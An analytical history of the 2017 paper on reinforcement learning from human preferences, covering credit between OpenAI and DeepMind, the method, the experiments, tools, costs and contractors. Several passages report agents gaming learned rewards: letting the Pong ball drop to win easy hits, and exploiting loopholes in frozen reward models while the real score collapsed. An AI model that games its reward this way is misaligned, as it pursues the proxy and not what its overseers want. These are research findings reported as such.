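There is even less evidence of what Martic did. His name is on the paper and DeepMind's announcement, and Amodei included him when listing the authors for Wiblin, but none of these sources describes his work. Inferring from Leike's remark about research engineers that Martic did the programming would be a guess.

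Legg was the most senior person on DeepMind's side. He was one of the three founders who interviewed Leike, who became the paper's second author, so he had some part in bringing Leike to DeepMind. He may also have been one of the founders Amodei knew, but Amodei didn't name them. Legg's contribution to the research itself, whether ideas, advice or approval, is not recorded in any of these accounts.

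Amodei managed Christiano, argued for human feedback, and encouraged the two laboratories to work together. He also had practical experience with neural networks from helping to lead the project that developed the speech recognition system Deep Speech 2. In an interview, he referred to "this recent paper that Paul and I wrote". This was probably shorthand and not a claim that two people at OpenAI did nearly everything, because he named all six authors later in the same interview.

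Christiano and Leike also leave people out. Leike's 2023 account omits Brown, as well as Martic and Legg, his colleagues at DeepMind. Christiano names only Amodei in connection with the 2017 project. People remember those they worked with most closely, and none of the three was trying to give a complete list.

This matters most for Christiano, whose account of how the project began is the fullest and comes from OpenAI's side. He doesn't mention that DeepMind took part, but that doesn't show its contribution was minor. He was explaining his own reasons for working on RLHF and had no need to describe what everyone else did. He also leaves out Brown, who worked at OpenAI and is listed third on the paper. He doesn't mention DeepMind in the TIME interview either, but that interview is condensed from a longer conversation.

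Several of the most important tasks therefore can't be assigned to a person or even a laboratory, including proposing the collaboration, deciding to use comparisons of short clips, programming the reward model, running the experiments and writing the paper. The authors made some of the human judgments themselves, choosing between clips to train the robot to do a backflip, but they don't say which of them did this.

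## The method and the experiments

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model at the same time. At the start, the policy acted at random and the reward model's scores meant nothing, so the system could learn its goal only from comparisons of clips.

### Three processes at once

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment. The reward model supplies a predicted reward at every step, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it.
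2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. A training program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers that the person has given so far.

These processes run in parallel. While the person compares two clips, the agent keeps training with the latest version of the reward model, and a simulator lets it train much faster than real time. According to OpenAI's announcement, the agent in the backflip experiment gained about 70 hours of simulated experience while a person spent less than an hour comparing clips.

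This arrangement makes RL harder because the same move may earn a high reward early in training and a low one later, once the person's answers have changed the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which other researchers had already used successfully when rewards changed. These methods shift the policy towards actions that have been earning more reward. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. They kept settings that worked well for ordinary RL and changed only the bonus that favours varied actions in the robots' policy.

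### Turning comparisons into rewards

When the person declines to compare two clips, the program discards the pair. It records every other answer as two numbers, μ₁ for clip 1 and μ₂ for clip 2. The preferred clip gets 1 and the other gets 0, or each gets ½ if the person calls a tie.

These answers don't contain a reward for any single step, so the reward model can't learn by copying correct rewards. Christiano and colleagues instead use it to predict the person's choices. Let R₁ be the total reward that the model predicts over the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the total for clip 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

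P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to get scores from pairwise choices. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for clip 1 and 1.0 for clip 2. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.0) is about 2.72, so P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same P, because only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and the program shifts and rescales the predicted rewards before the policy trains on them.

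When the totals are far apart, the formula treats the person's choice as almost certain. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is easy, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. They describe this adjustment only in words. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by researchers at both laboratories, write it as

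P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

The 0.05 is there because a random answer picks each clip half the time. In the example, P′ = 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the person chose:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P′ + μ₂ log(1 − P′)]

The sum is over the stored comparisons, and log is the natural logarithm. If the person picks clip 1 in the example, the loss for that comparison is −log 0.708 = 0.345. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is −log 0.292 = 1.231, and training pushes the two clips' totals closer together or reverses their order.

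The adjustment for random answers limits the effect of an accidental wrong answer. Suppose the two clips' totals are 10 and 0, and the person picks the worse clip by mistake. Without the adjustment, the loss would be about 10, and the network would change a lot to fit that one answer. With the adjustment, the loss is about 3. The assumed error rate also looks reasonable. If 10 percent of answers are random, about 5 percent will be wrong, and Ibarz and colleagues later observed mistake rates of 5 to 10 percent in their experiments with people.

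People compare whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. If a person prefers a clip in which a spaceship dodges a shot and then destroys an enemy, their choice doesn't show which event mattered. The network can learn this only over many comparisons, as people keep preferring clips in which an enemy is destroyed but not those in which the ship only dodges.

### Choosing which clips to compare

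The system uses an ensemble of three reward models. Each one trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The program puts the three models' predictions on a common scale and averages them to get the policy's reward. For each model, it sets aside about 37 percent of the comparisons to check whether the model can predict answers it hasn't trained on.

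The ensemble also helps to choose which pairs of clips the person compares. The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, uses each reward model to predict the person's choice, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions differ most. If the three models give clip 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being chosen, the person's answer will show that at least one of them was badly wrong. If all three give 0.5, the person is unlikely to see the pair, because the predictions are the same even though each is uncertain.

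The person answers most frequently at the beginning. On Atari, the first 500 comparisons come from an agent acting at random, before any RL training. After that, the rate of questions is roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the amount of training so far. The rate halves by the time T reaches 5 million, and by 50 million it has fallen to one eleventh of its starting value. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons come from the random agent, and the rate then falls in the same way but sooner.

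Early comparisons give the agent a goal, so that it doesn't settle into a bad policy that it can't recover from. Later comparisons cover situations that only a competent agent reaches. On Atari, the reward models train on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that the many older ones don't outweigh the new ones.

### Removing other clues about the goal

To test whether comparisons are enough, Christiano and colleagues had to remove other information about the task. Many environments end a run when the agent dies or falls over, and an agent can learn from this that falling is bad even if it never sees a reward. The researchers stopped sending that signal and, in every game but Pong, added a penalty to the true reward instead. The agent could learn about this penalty only through comparisons.

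The researchers also blacked out the score on the Atari screen, since a network could have learned to read it. They hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. They removed a penalty for large joint forces from the robots' true rewards, because a person watching a clip can't see those forces. These changes make the experiments more convincing, although the last one also means that the researchers adapted the goal to what people could judge.

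### The robot tasks

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged robot called Ant walk. A person made 700 comparisons for each. Christiano and colleagues measured the agent's performance by the true reward, which the agent did not receive. They compared the results with those of agents that learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons and with ordinary RL on the true reward.

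With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight tasks, although its progress was less steady. Human comparisons were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, it took one to two times as many human comparisons to get the same result.

Contractors made these comparisons for six of the tasks, following written rules rather than their own tastes. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the rule was to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, or the one with the higher centre if the distances were close. These rules resemble the true rewards, which makes sense for a test with a known right answer. As a result, the robot experiments mainly tested whether people could pass on a goal that the researchers had already put into words.

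On Ant, human comparisons did clearly better than synthetic ones, probably because the researchers had given people written instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful. So the improvement came partly from the researchers, who had described a better goal in their instructions than the one programmed into the reward.

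Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. One of the paper's three reviewers for NIPS 2017 found this highly unexpected. The comparisons contain no information beyond the true reward, so the reviewer thought the agents should do strictly worse, and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from. The reward model assigns some reward to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward, so the agent is rewarded before it succeeds. In the conference version, they add that the scale of the rewards or the exploration bonus might also account for the difference. An agent can learn faster from a helpful approximation than from an exact reward that comes late, so the reviewer's argument isn't decisive.

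The researchers' explanation also has some independent support. Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system as a side project, and he reports in the notes to his code that his reward model for Pong seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, even though it had learned from synthetic comparisons based only on points. But he judged this by looking at a graph and didn't test whether it made learning faster.

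A more serious weakness is that each human result comes from a single run, whereas Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for the synthetic comparisons and for ordinary RL. Deep RL can give very different results when only the random seed changes. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes rerunning three copies of a job that had successfully trained a dot to move to the centre of a square, and finding that settings he had thought were fine succeeded only one time in three.

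A lucky or unlucky run could therefore explain the gap between human and synthetic comparisons on any one robot task, including Ant, but luck is much less likely to explain why human comparisons worked reasonably well on all eight tasks.

### The Atari games

The seven Atari games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each game, after playing it for five minutes. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Each game had one run with human comparisons, while the other results are averages of three runs.

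The paper is unclear about how many synthetic comparisons were used. Christiano and colleagues write that they used 350, 700 or 1,400, as on the robot tasks, but a few lines later they discuss results with "only 3,300" synthetic comparisons. They also say that human comparisons often did about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic ones, and 3,300 is 40 percent less than 5,500. A total of 350 isn't possible on their schedule, which begins with 500 comparisons before training.

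The likeliest explanation is that someone copied the sentence from the robot results and forgot to change the numbers. The mistake is in the conference version and is still in the online version of February 2023. Ibarz and colleagues list the 2017 scores under 3,300 and 5,500 comparisons, which supports this reading. Their list leaves out Space Invaders, but it also includes their own results with a different RL algorithm, called DQN, and synthetic comparisons:

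| Game | 2017 method, 3,300 comparisons | 2017 method, 5,500 comparisons | DQN, 3,400 comparisons | DQN, 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The method had more trouble with the Atari games than with the robots. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or nearly match ordinary RL. On Seaquest and Q*bert, the agent came close to ordinary RL but took longer. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it improved a lot but never caught up, though it often passed the first level of Space Invaders.

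On most games, human comparisons did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the shortfall. The contractors made mistakes, and different contractors working on the same run may have judged clips differently. They also worked at uneven rates, so many comparisons could come from one short period of training, when the agent was doing much the same thing in every clip.

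Q*bert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, and with human comparisons the agent never learned to beat the first level. Synthetic comparisons worked much better there, so the human judgments were probably the problem. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of Q*bert can be confusing. Consistent with this, Ibarz and colleagues later found that over short stretches of play, a reward model trained on human comparisons missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two.

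In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues described the failures more bluntly than the paper did, writing that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games and naming Breakout and Q*bert. This overstates the failure on Breakout, at least with synthetic comparisons, since the agent reached a score of 20.

On Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than those trained on synthetic comparisons or directly on the game's score. The player scores by overtaking other cars, which an agent acting at random almost never manages. It therefore learns almost nothing from the score, or from a program that compares clips by their score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent a way to improve.

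This is good evidence that people can provide useful guidance that the official reward lacks, but the size of the advantage depended on the RL algorithm. Christiano and colleagues note that their agent did about as well with human comparisons as DQN does with the game's score. And as the table shows, Ibarz and colleagues' DQN agent learned Enduro well from synthetic comparisons, where the 2017 agent had scored zero.

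Human guidance can also be harmful. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents in nine games using human comparisons and demonstrations by an expert player. The human comparisons did better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider. In Pong and Breakout, people favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, even though hitting the ball isn't the point of either game. The agent sometimes let the ball drop because it could then get an easy hit when play restarted.

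### Teaching new behaviours

The robot and Atari experiments tested the method on tasks that already had a reward. To show what it was for, Christiano and colleagues also taught agents three behaviours that had none:

- Hopper learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, in under an hour.
- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
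- A car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars rather than pass them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It managed this for much of the time, but changes in the background confused it.

Without a true reward, the researchers couldn't score these agents, so they published videos for readers to judge. Because a backflip is easy to recognise, the videos are convincing evidence that the agents learned roughly the right behaviour, but they don't show how often training failed.

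The researchers made these comparisons themselves. They knew how the algorithm worked and what the finished behaviour should look like, so these experiments didn't test whether a non-expert could teach an agent something new. DeepMind's announcement gives a different impression. In it, Leike and colleagues write that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert can be enough to train the system in some cases, "including teaching it entirely new complex behaviours", and give the backflip as an example.

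Contractors may also have tried one of the new tasks, since their instructions include an entry for the Enduro variant. But Christiano and colleagues state that the agents they present learned from the authors' feedback. The evidence that non-experts can use the method comes from the robot and Atari benchmarks, where the contractors had rules to follow.

### How much behaviour people reviewed

In the paper's abstract, Christiano and colleagues claim that people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The Atari experiments bear this out. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover

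5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 steps

The agent trained for 50 million steps, so 275,000 steps is 0.55 percent of its training. Ibarz and colleagues do the same calculation for their own experiments and get 340,000 steps from 6,800 comparisons, which is also less than 1 percent.

However, in the abstract on the conference's website, Christiano and colleagues put the share lower, at about 0.1 percent. DeepMind gives the same figure in its announcement. For an Atari run, 0.1 percent would be 50,000 steps, or only 1,000 comparisons, but the contractors made more than five times that many.

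The new behaviours don't fit even the more cautious claim. For the Enduro variant, people made about 1,300 comparisons, which covered 65,000 steps if the clips were as long as in the other Atari experiments. Training lasted 4 million frames. People therefore reviewed 1.6 percent of the agent's behaviour if "frames" means steps, or 6.5 percent if it means frames of the original game, since each step spans four of those. For the backflip, people compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, or 45 minutes of footage, which is 1.1 percent of the 70 hours of experience that OpenAI reported.

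These calculations count every clip as new footage. If some clips overlapped, people saw a smaller share of distinct behaviour than calculated. The backflip figure is close enough to 1 percent that rounding could also explain the difference, but the Enduro figure is harder to explain.

The result still holds, because the percentage is a poor measure of human effort. A person who answers 1,000 questions does the same work whether the agent trains for 4 million steps or 50 million, but the percentage is much lower with 50 million. The number of comparisons and the hours they took are better measures. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, and each experiment with human feedback took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

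### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues also changed or removed parts of the system to see which ones it needed. They used synthetic comparisons in all of these tests, 700 for each robot task and usually 5,500 for each Atari game. They again averaged the results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games.

In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training and none afterward. The agents did badly, and in Pong some of them learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of moves indefinitely.

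Leike described this kind of failure to Wiblin. An untrained Pong player wins very few points, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little that scoring is good. Once the agent could return every ball, it faced situations the comparisons had never covered. A person still comparing clips could have preferred a winning shot to an endless rally, which would have changed the reward model.

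Ibarz and colleagues found that even a reward model from a successful run isn't safe to reuse. They froze such models and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. When feedback continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops. The method therefore depends partly on ongoing comparisons, and a developer can't just collect them once at the start.

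Another test trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons between clips. On the robot tasks this worked much worse, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, neither approach was consistently better. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent about which clip was better than about how good each one was, and these tests did not measure that difference in consistency.

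The length of the clips also mattered. On the robot tasks, the researchers found that they would need many more comparisons to get the same results if they showed single frames instead of clips. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length. The researchers used clips of roughly that length.

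Choosing questions by disagreement was the most doubtful part of the design. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and report that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it was no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates. Rahtz's early experiments also went better with random pairs.

Researchers have kept using the idea anyway. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls ensemble disagreement the most common way to choose questions by uncertainty, and cites the 2017 paper for it. But even a better measure of uncertainty may help only a little. In one test in *LEMUR* (2026), which deals with people whose preferences conflict, picking the most uncertain pairs improved only modestly on random choice. The amount of behaviour each question covered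 made a bigger difference.

Rahtz's version suggests that several other refinements were optional. He used a single reward model, requested comparisons at a constant rate, and left out the allowance for random answers because he couldn't see how to implement it usefully. His agents still learned to play Pong from synthetic comparisons and to stay level with other cars in Enduro from human comparisons. He didn't try the robot tasks or the harder Atari games, where the refinements may have mattered more.

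After these simplifications, the method is close to the basic loop of earlier preference-based RL, but with deep networks. Two of the three NIPS reviewers doubted that this was much of an advance. One of them called the method a trivial extension of earlier work that involved no major difficulties. The third recommended acceptance, citing the importance of the problem and the quality of the experiments.

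Rahtz's experience is evidence against the claim that there were no major difficulties. He worked from the published paper and expected the project to take three months, but it took eight. He spent a couple of those months on failures he eventually traced to the scaling of rewards and pixel values. The reward model was predicting comparisons accurately, so he had no obvious sign of where the problem was. Getting the system to work on even a simple test environment took four times as long as writing the first version of the code.

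He was working part-time and still learning, so an experienced team would have been faster. But the 2017 researchers had no working design to copy and had to find out for themselves which details mattered.

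## Who supplied the environments, software, computing power and human labels

Christiano and colleagues had to work out the details of their method themselves, but they took most of the surrounding software from elsewhere. They used two simulators, two software libraries and two published RL algorithms. OpenAI, DeepMind and Google each made some of these, and university researchers made most of the rest.

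| Input | Use in the project | Makers | Terms in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) | Running the Atari games | University of Alberta, with one author at a Vancouver company | Free software |
| MuJoCo | Simulating the robots | University of Washington | Licence from a company, Roboti LLC |
| OpenAI Gym | Connecting the agent to both simulators | OpenAI | Free software |
| TensorFlow | Building and training the neural networks | Google | Free software |
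| A3C, in its synchronous form, A2C | Training the Atari agents | DeepMind | Published algorithm |
| TRPO | Training the robots | University of California, Berkeley | Published algorithm |

### The simulators and libraries

The Atari games were commercial products for a home console that went on sale in 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented ALE, software that turns these games into RL problems. ALE passes joystick moves to Stella, an open-source program that imitates the console, and returns the picture on the screen. For each game, it also works out the score and whether the game has ended, and the change in score serves as the reward. It can run a game about a hundred times faster than a person would play it.

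Three of ALE's four authors worked at the University of Alberta, and the fourth, Yavar Naddaf, worked at Empirical Results, a Vancouver company. They released ALE under the GNU General Public License, so anyone could use and modify it without paying.

Some of these people later worked for DeepMind. Marc Bellemare and Joel Veness were among Legg's co-authors on DeepMind's 2015 Atari paper. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, September 2017) lists Veness at DeepMind and Michael Bowling at both Alberta and DeepMind. Bellemare was by then at Google Brain, but had done his part of that work at DeepMind. DeepMind therefore employed people who knew ALE very well, and Leike's team could have asked them for advice. But DeepMind didn't control access to ALE, which researchers had already used in hundreds of papers.

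MuJoCo calculates how jointed bodies move and what happens when they touch the ground or each other. Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa described it in 2012, and it came from Todorov's laboratory at the University of Washington. Roboti LLC later sold it, and The Robot Report, a trade publication, mentions customers with paid licences. Someone on the 2017 project presumably had a licence too, but Christiano and colleagues don't say which laboratory obtained it.

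Google DeepMind now owns MuJoCo, but DeepMind bought it only in October 2021, as Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) announced in *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics*. That was more than four years after the paper, so DeepMind can't take credit for supplying MuJoCo to the project as its owner.

OpenAI supplied Gym, which Greg Brockman and six co-authors introduced in 2016. Gym gives many environments the same set of commands, so a researcher can move an agent between them with few code changes. Christiano and colleagues used both ALE and MuJoCo through Gym. Gym also included the eight robot tasks, each with a reward function, so OpenAI supplied these tasks in the form the project used, although the MuJoCo physics simulator came from the University of Washington.

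Gym saved the researchers some work, but they could have managed without it. Both simulators were several years older than Gym, and DeepMind had trained agents on Atari games through ALE before OpenAI existed.

Google developed TensorFlow, the neural-network library. Crediting DeepMind with it would be a mistake, because DeepMind was a separate laboratory in the same corporate group, and OpenAI could download the library as easily as DeepMind could.

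### The RL algorithms

DeepMind researchers published A3C in 2016. In A3C, several copies of the agent play at once, and each updates a shared neural network without waiting for the others. A2C waits for all the copies, then updates the network once using their combined experience. In the 2017 Atari experiments, 16 copies took five steps each between updates, so each update used 80 steps of play.

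Christiano and colleagues also took the design of the Atari policy network and the standard way of preparing screen images from the 2015 paper that Legg co-wrote. The console sometimes drew an object only on every other frame, so the program merged neighbouring frames to stop objects from vanishing. It then gave the network four frames at a time so that the network could detect which way objects were moving.

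The Atari agents therefore drew heavily on DeepMind's work, and one of the 2017 authors connects the paper to that work. But DeepMind had published the designs, so OpenAI could use them without DeepMind's help. OpenAI also published its own A2C code, which Rahtz adapted for his reproduction of the 2017 paper, according to SourcePulse's directory entry for his software, *learning-from-human-preferences by mrahtz*. Christiano and colleagues don't say whose A2C code they used.

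John Schulman and four colleagues at Berkeley published TRPO in 2015. The algorithm limits how much the policy can change in one update, so that a misleading batch of experience does less damage. Schulman, the lead author, had moved to OpenAI by June 2016 and was one of Gym's authors. OpenAI therefore employed him during the 2017 project, but not when he published TRPO. He is neither an author of the 2017 paper nor thanked in it.

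### Did DeepMind bring Atari and OpenAI the robots?

DeepMind was well known for its Atari research, and Christiano and colleagues used the same seven games as DeepMind's first Atari paper, from 2013. OpenAI had packaged the robot tasks, employed TRPO's lead author and written the backflip reward function used for comparison. These connections don't establish that DeepMind was responsible for the Atari experiments and OpenAI for the robot ones.

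However, the tools' origins don't divide this way. Alberta researchers made ALE, and the project used it through OpenAI's software. Washington researchers made MuJoCo, and two of them, Erez and Tassa, were soon publishing robot tasks for DeepMind. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced MuJoCo tasks for robots including a hopper, a cheetah, a walker, a swimmer, a reacher and a pendulum. Six of the eight robots in the 2017 experiments have the same names. The suite came out about seven months after the paper, so DeepMind evidently had people who could work on simulated robots as well as games.

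The two announcements don't support dividing the experiments between the laboratories either. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind showed the backflip alongside Q*bert, Enduro and Pong, and OpenAI showed it alongside Seaquest, Space Invaders, Breakout, Pong and Enduro. Both laboratories presented all the experiments as joint work, and neither said who had run which ones.

The contractors who compared clips had separate instructions for the robot and Atari experiments, but both sets listed "@tom" as the contact for technical problems. At least one person was therefore involved in collecting human feedback for both kinds of experiment, which is the best evidence against a strict split of the experiments between the laboratories. One laboratory may still have run more of the Atari training and the other more of the robot training.

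### What the authors changed in the environments

Other people built the environments, but the 2017 authors had to alter them. Their agents were supposed to learn the goal only from comparisons, whereas ALE and Gym are designed partly to give an agent feedback on its performance. ALE's main functions include reading the score and detecting the end of a game, and the researchers had to hide both kinds of information from the agent.

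The researchers blacked out the score in each game and let the game restart as usual, without signalling to the agent that anything had ended. For the robots, they overrode Gym's rules for ending a run early and removed its penalty for large joint forces.

These changes took judgment, since a subtle clue left in the environment could have made the method look better than it was. Credit for them belongs to the 2017 team, not the makers of ALE or Gym, but Christiano and colleagues don't say who noticed the problem or wrote the code.

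The researchers also didn't use ALE's ability to save the exact state of a game and return to it later. This would have let them show people two clips that began from the same moment, as the Oregon State group had done. But a method that relies on returning to an exact earlier state would be hard to use on a real robot.

### The cost of computing

Christiano and colleagues ran the Atari experiments on a Google cloud virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics processor, according to a footnote in the online version. The machine cost about $700 a month and training took about a day, so they put the computing cost at about $25.

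Christiano and colleagues mention the price of computing to argue that there was already less to gain from reducing the number of human comparisons. They estimate that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and bring the total with computing to about $61. Halving the number of comparisons would save only $18. This counters the objection that human judgments were too expensive, at least for tasks that a person can judge in a few seconds. They dropped both the argument and the footnote from the conference version.

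The $25 figure makes it possible to estimate the cost of all the reported Atari runs. For each of the seven games, the researchers averaged three runs for ordinary RL and three for each number of synthetic comparisons, and they did one run with human comparisons. If their figures show three different numbers of synthetic comparisons, the main experiments took

7 × (3 + 3 × 3 + 1) = 91 runs

They also tested the effect of changing or removing parts of the system. If they tried five such changes on every game, with three runs each, these tests took

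7 × 5 × 3 = 105 runs

The total is 196 runs, which at $25 each comes to $4,900. One result averages two runs instead of three, so the true count may be slightly lower.

This estimate, based on the published description, omits the robot tasks, the new driving behaviour in Enduro, and the runs the researchers discarded while getting the system to work, of which there were probably many. Even if they discarded ten Atari runs for every one they reported, the total would be about $54,000, or roughly 0.2 percent of the expenses OpenAI reported for 2017.

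Neither laboratory therefore deserves much credit for supplying computing power. A university group with a modest grant could have paid for the reported Atari runs, and DeepMind's access to a much larger company's resources made little difference at this scale. Six months of one researcher's salary would have cost far more than $4,900. The laboratories also provided the time of people who knew how to make deep RL work, which was harder to replace.

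Being able to use several machines at once mattered, because 196 day-long runs would take more than six months if done one after another, and the researchers would have learned from their mistakes very slowly. An employer that lets its staff start twenty experiments without asking for permission gives them help that the computing bill doesn't reflect. Both laboratories could easily have done this, so it isn't a reason to credit one more than the other.

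Christiano and colleagues don't say who paid for the Google cloud machines used in the Atari experiments, and the choice of provider doesn't show whether it was OpenAI or DeepMind. Google had the same parent company as DeepMind, but it also rented the same machines to the public. OpenAI may well have paid, since its staff also used Google's cloud. The feedback software that OpenAI released later that summer stored its video clips there.

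### The people who compared the clips

Christiano and colleagues thank Tyler Adkisson, Mandy Beri, Jessica Richards, Heather Tran and "other contractors" for providing the training data. They don't say how many contractors there were in total, which laboratory hired them, how much they earned or where they worked. The $36 estimate is what the comparisons would cost at the minimum wage, not a record of anyone's pay.

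The total work was small. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games and 700 for each of six robot tasks, or 42,700 in total. At the footnote's rate of 1,000 an hour, that is about 43 hours, or around $310 at the minimum wage. This leaves out the time contractors spent learning the games or waiting for clips, and any comparisons from discarded runs.

The difficult part was getting people to answer at the right times, because the agent kept training while a contractor worked and needed more answers early on than later. On the published Atari schedule, after the first 500 comparisons, half of the remaining 5,000 were due during the first 11.6 million of the 50 million training steps. If a run takes a day at a steady speed, those steps take about five and a half hours. A contractor who started in the evening instead of the morning would have been judging an agent that had already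 trained for several more hours.

Contractors therefore signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, then opened a web address that showed them one pair of clips after another. They could answer with the arrow keys, pressing left or right for the better clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell". The instructions allowed them to start up to ten minutes early or late for the robot tasks, and up to thirty for Atari. Christiano and colleagues attribute the uneven progress of their Hopper robot to one contractor who didn't keep to the schedule.

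The contractors also depended on whoever wrote their instructions. For Seaquest, in which the player commands a submarine, the instructions described running out of air as "very bad". OpenAI later noted in its announcement that the agent had learned to value oxygen. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, contractors had to prefer an arm that stayed at a medium distance throughout a clip over one that was close for part of it and far away for the rest. Most people wouldn't think of that rule themselves. The comparisons thus depended on both the contractors' attention and someone else's definition of the task, and Christiano and colleagues don't say who wrote it.

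Tom Brown probably kept the labelling system running from day to day. The server sometimes ran out of clips, and the instructions told contractors who had waited more than a couple of minutes to "please ping @tom on slack", a workplace messaging service. Brown is the only Tom among the six authors, and he did his work on the paper at OpenAI. The contractors probably had access to a messaging group in which he could respond quickly.

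This is some of the most specific evidence about what individual authors did, and it points to OpenAI. But someone who fixes a server doesn't necessarily recruit or pay the contractors, and the Slack group could have belonged to either laboratory. DeepMind's researchers may also have written instructions or checked the answers.

### RL-Teacher

OpenAI released RL-Teacher, its own software for collecting human feedback, on 3 August 2017, about seven weeks after the paper. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* (2017) introduced it as an open-source implementation of "our interface" for training AI systems with occasional human feedback. Its three main parts were a reward model, an example agent and a web page where people could compare clips. The system took fewer than 1,000 lines of code, excluding the agents.

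SourcePulse's *rl-teacher by nottombrown* shows that the original code belongs to the account nottombrown on the code-sharing site GitHub. The account is almost certainly Brown's, because his private email address in the latest online version of the 2017 paper begins with the same name.

In the documentation for *rl-teacher*, Brown, its maintainer, thanks Christiano and Amodei "for the design of this system" and for encouraging an open-source version. He credits Max Harms with writing substantial portions of the code, adapting and tuning the TRPO agent, and training a two-legged robot to do something like ballet. He also thanks Catherine Olsson for improving the documentation and Kevin Frans for a fast version of TRPO. Brown presumably wrote much of the remaining code, but the documentation does not fully list who wrote what.

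No one from DeepMind appears in these acknowledgements. This supports the view that OpenAI's side designed the feedback system and that Brown did much of the practical work on it. But "this system" could mean the entire method or only the software, and a maintainer thanking colleagues for their help with a release isn't trying to divide credit for an earlier paper.

RL-Teacher also isn't necessarily the code that produced the paper's results. Some of its settings match the published ones. For instance, the example in the documentation begins with 175 comparisons, a quarter of the 700 that people made for each robot task. But with synthetic feedback, RL-Teacher used a different formula from the paper's to reduce the rate of questions. The release also covered only the robots, and Harms published a separate version for Atari. Brown and his collaborators may have rewritten the original code,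 or cleaned up part of it for others to use.

The release made the method easier to try. Researchers who wanted to teach a robot a new behaviour no longer had to build a labelling website first, although they still needed a MuJoCo licence and a Google cloud storage account. OpenAI deserves credit for the release whether or not DeepMind helped write the original system.

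## From joint publication to separate work, 2017 to 2022

DeepMind announced the paper on its website on 12 June 2017, and OpenAI did the same a day later. Leike, Martic and Legg signed DeepMind's announcement, and Amodei, Christiano and Ray signed OpenAI's.

### Two announcements of one paper

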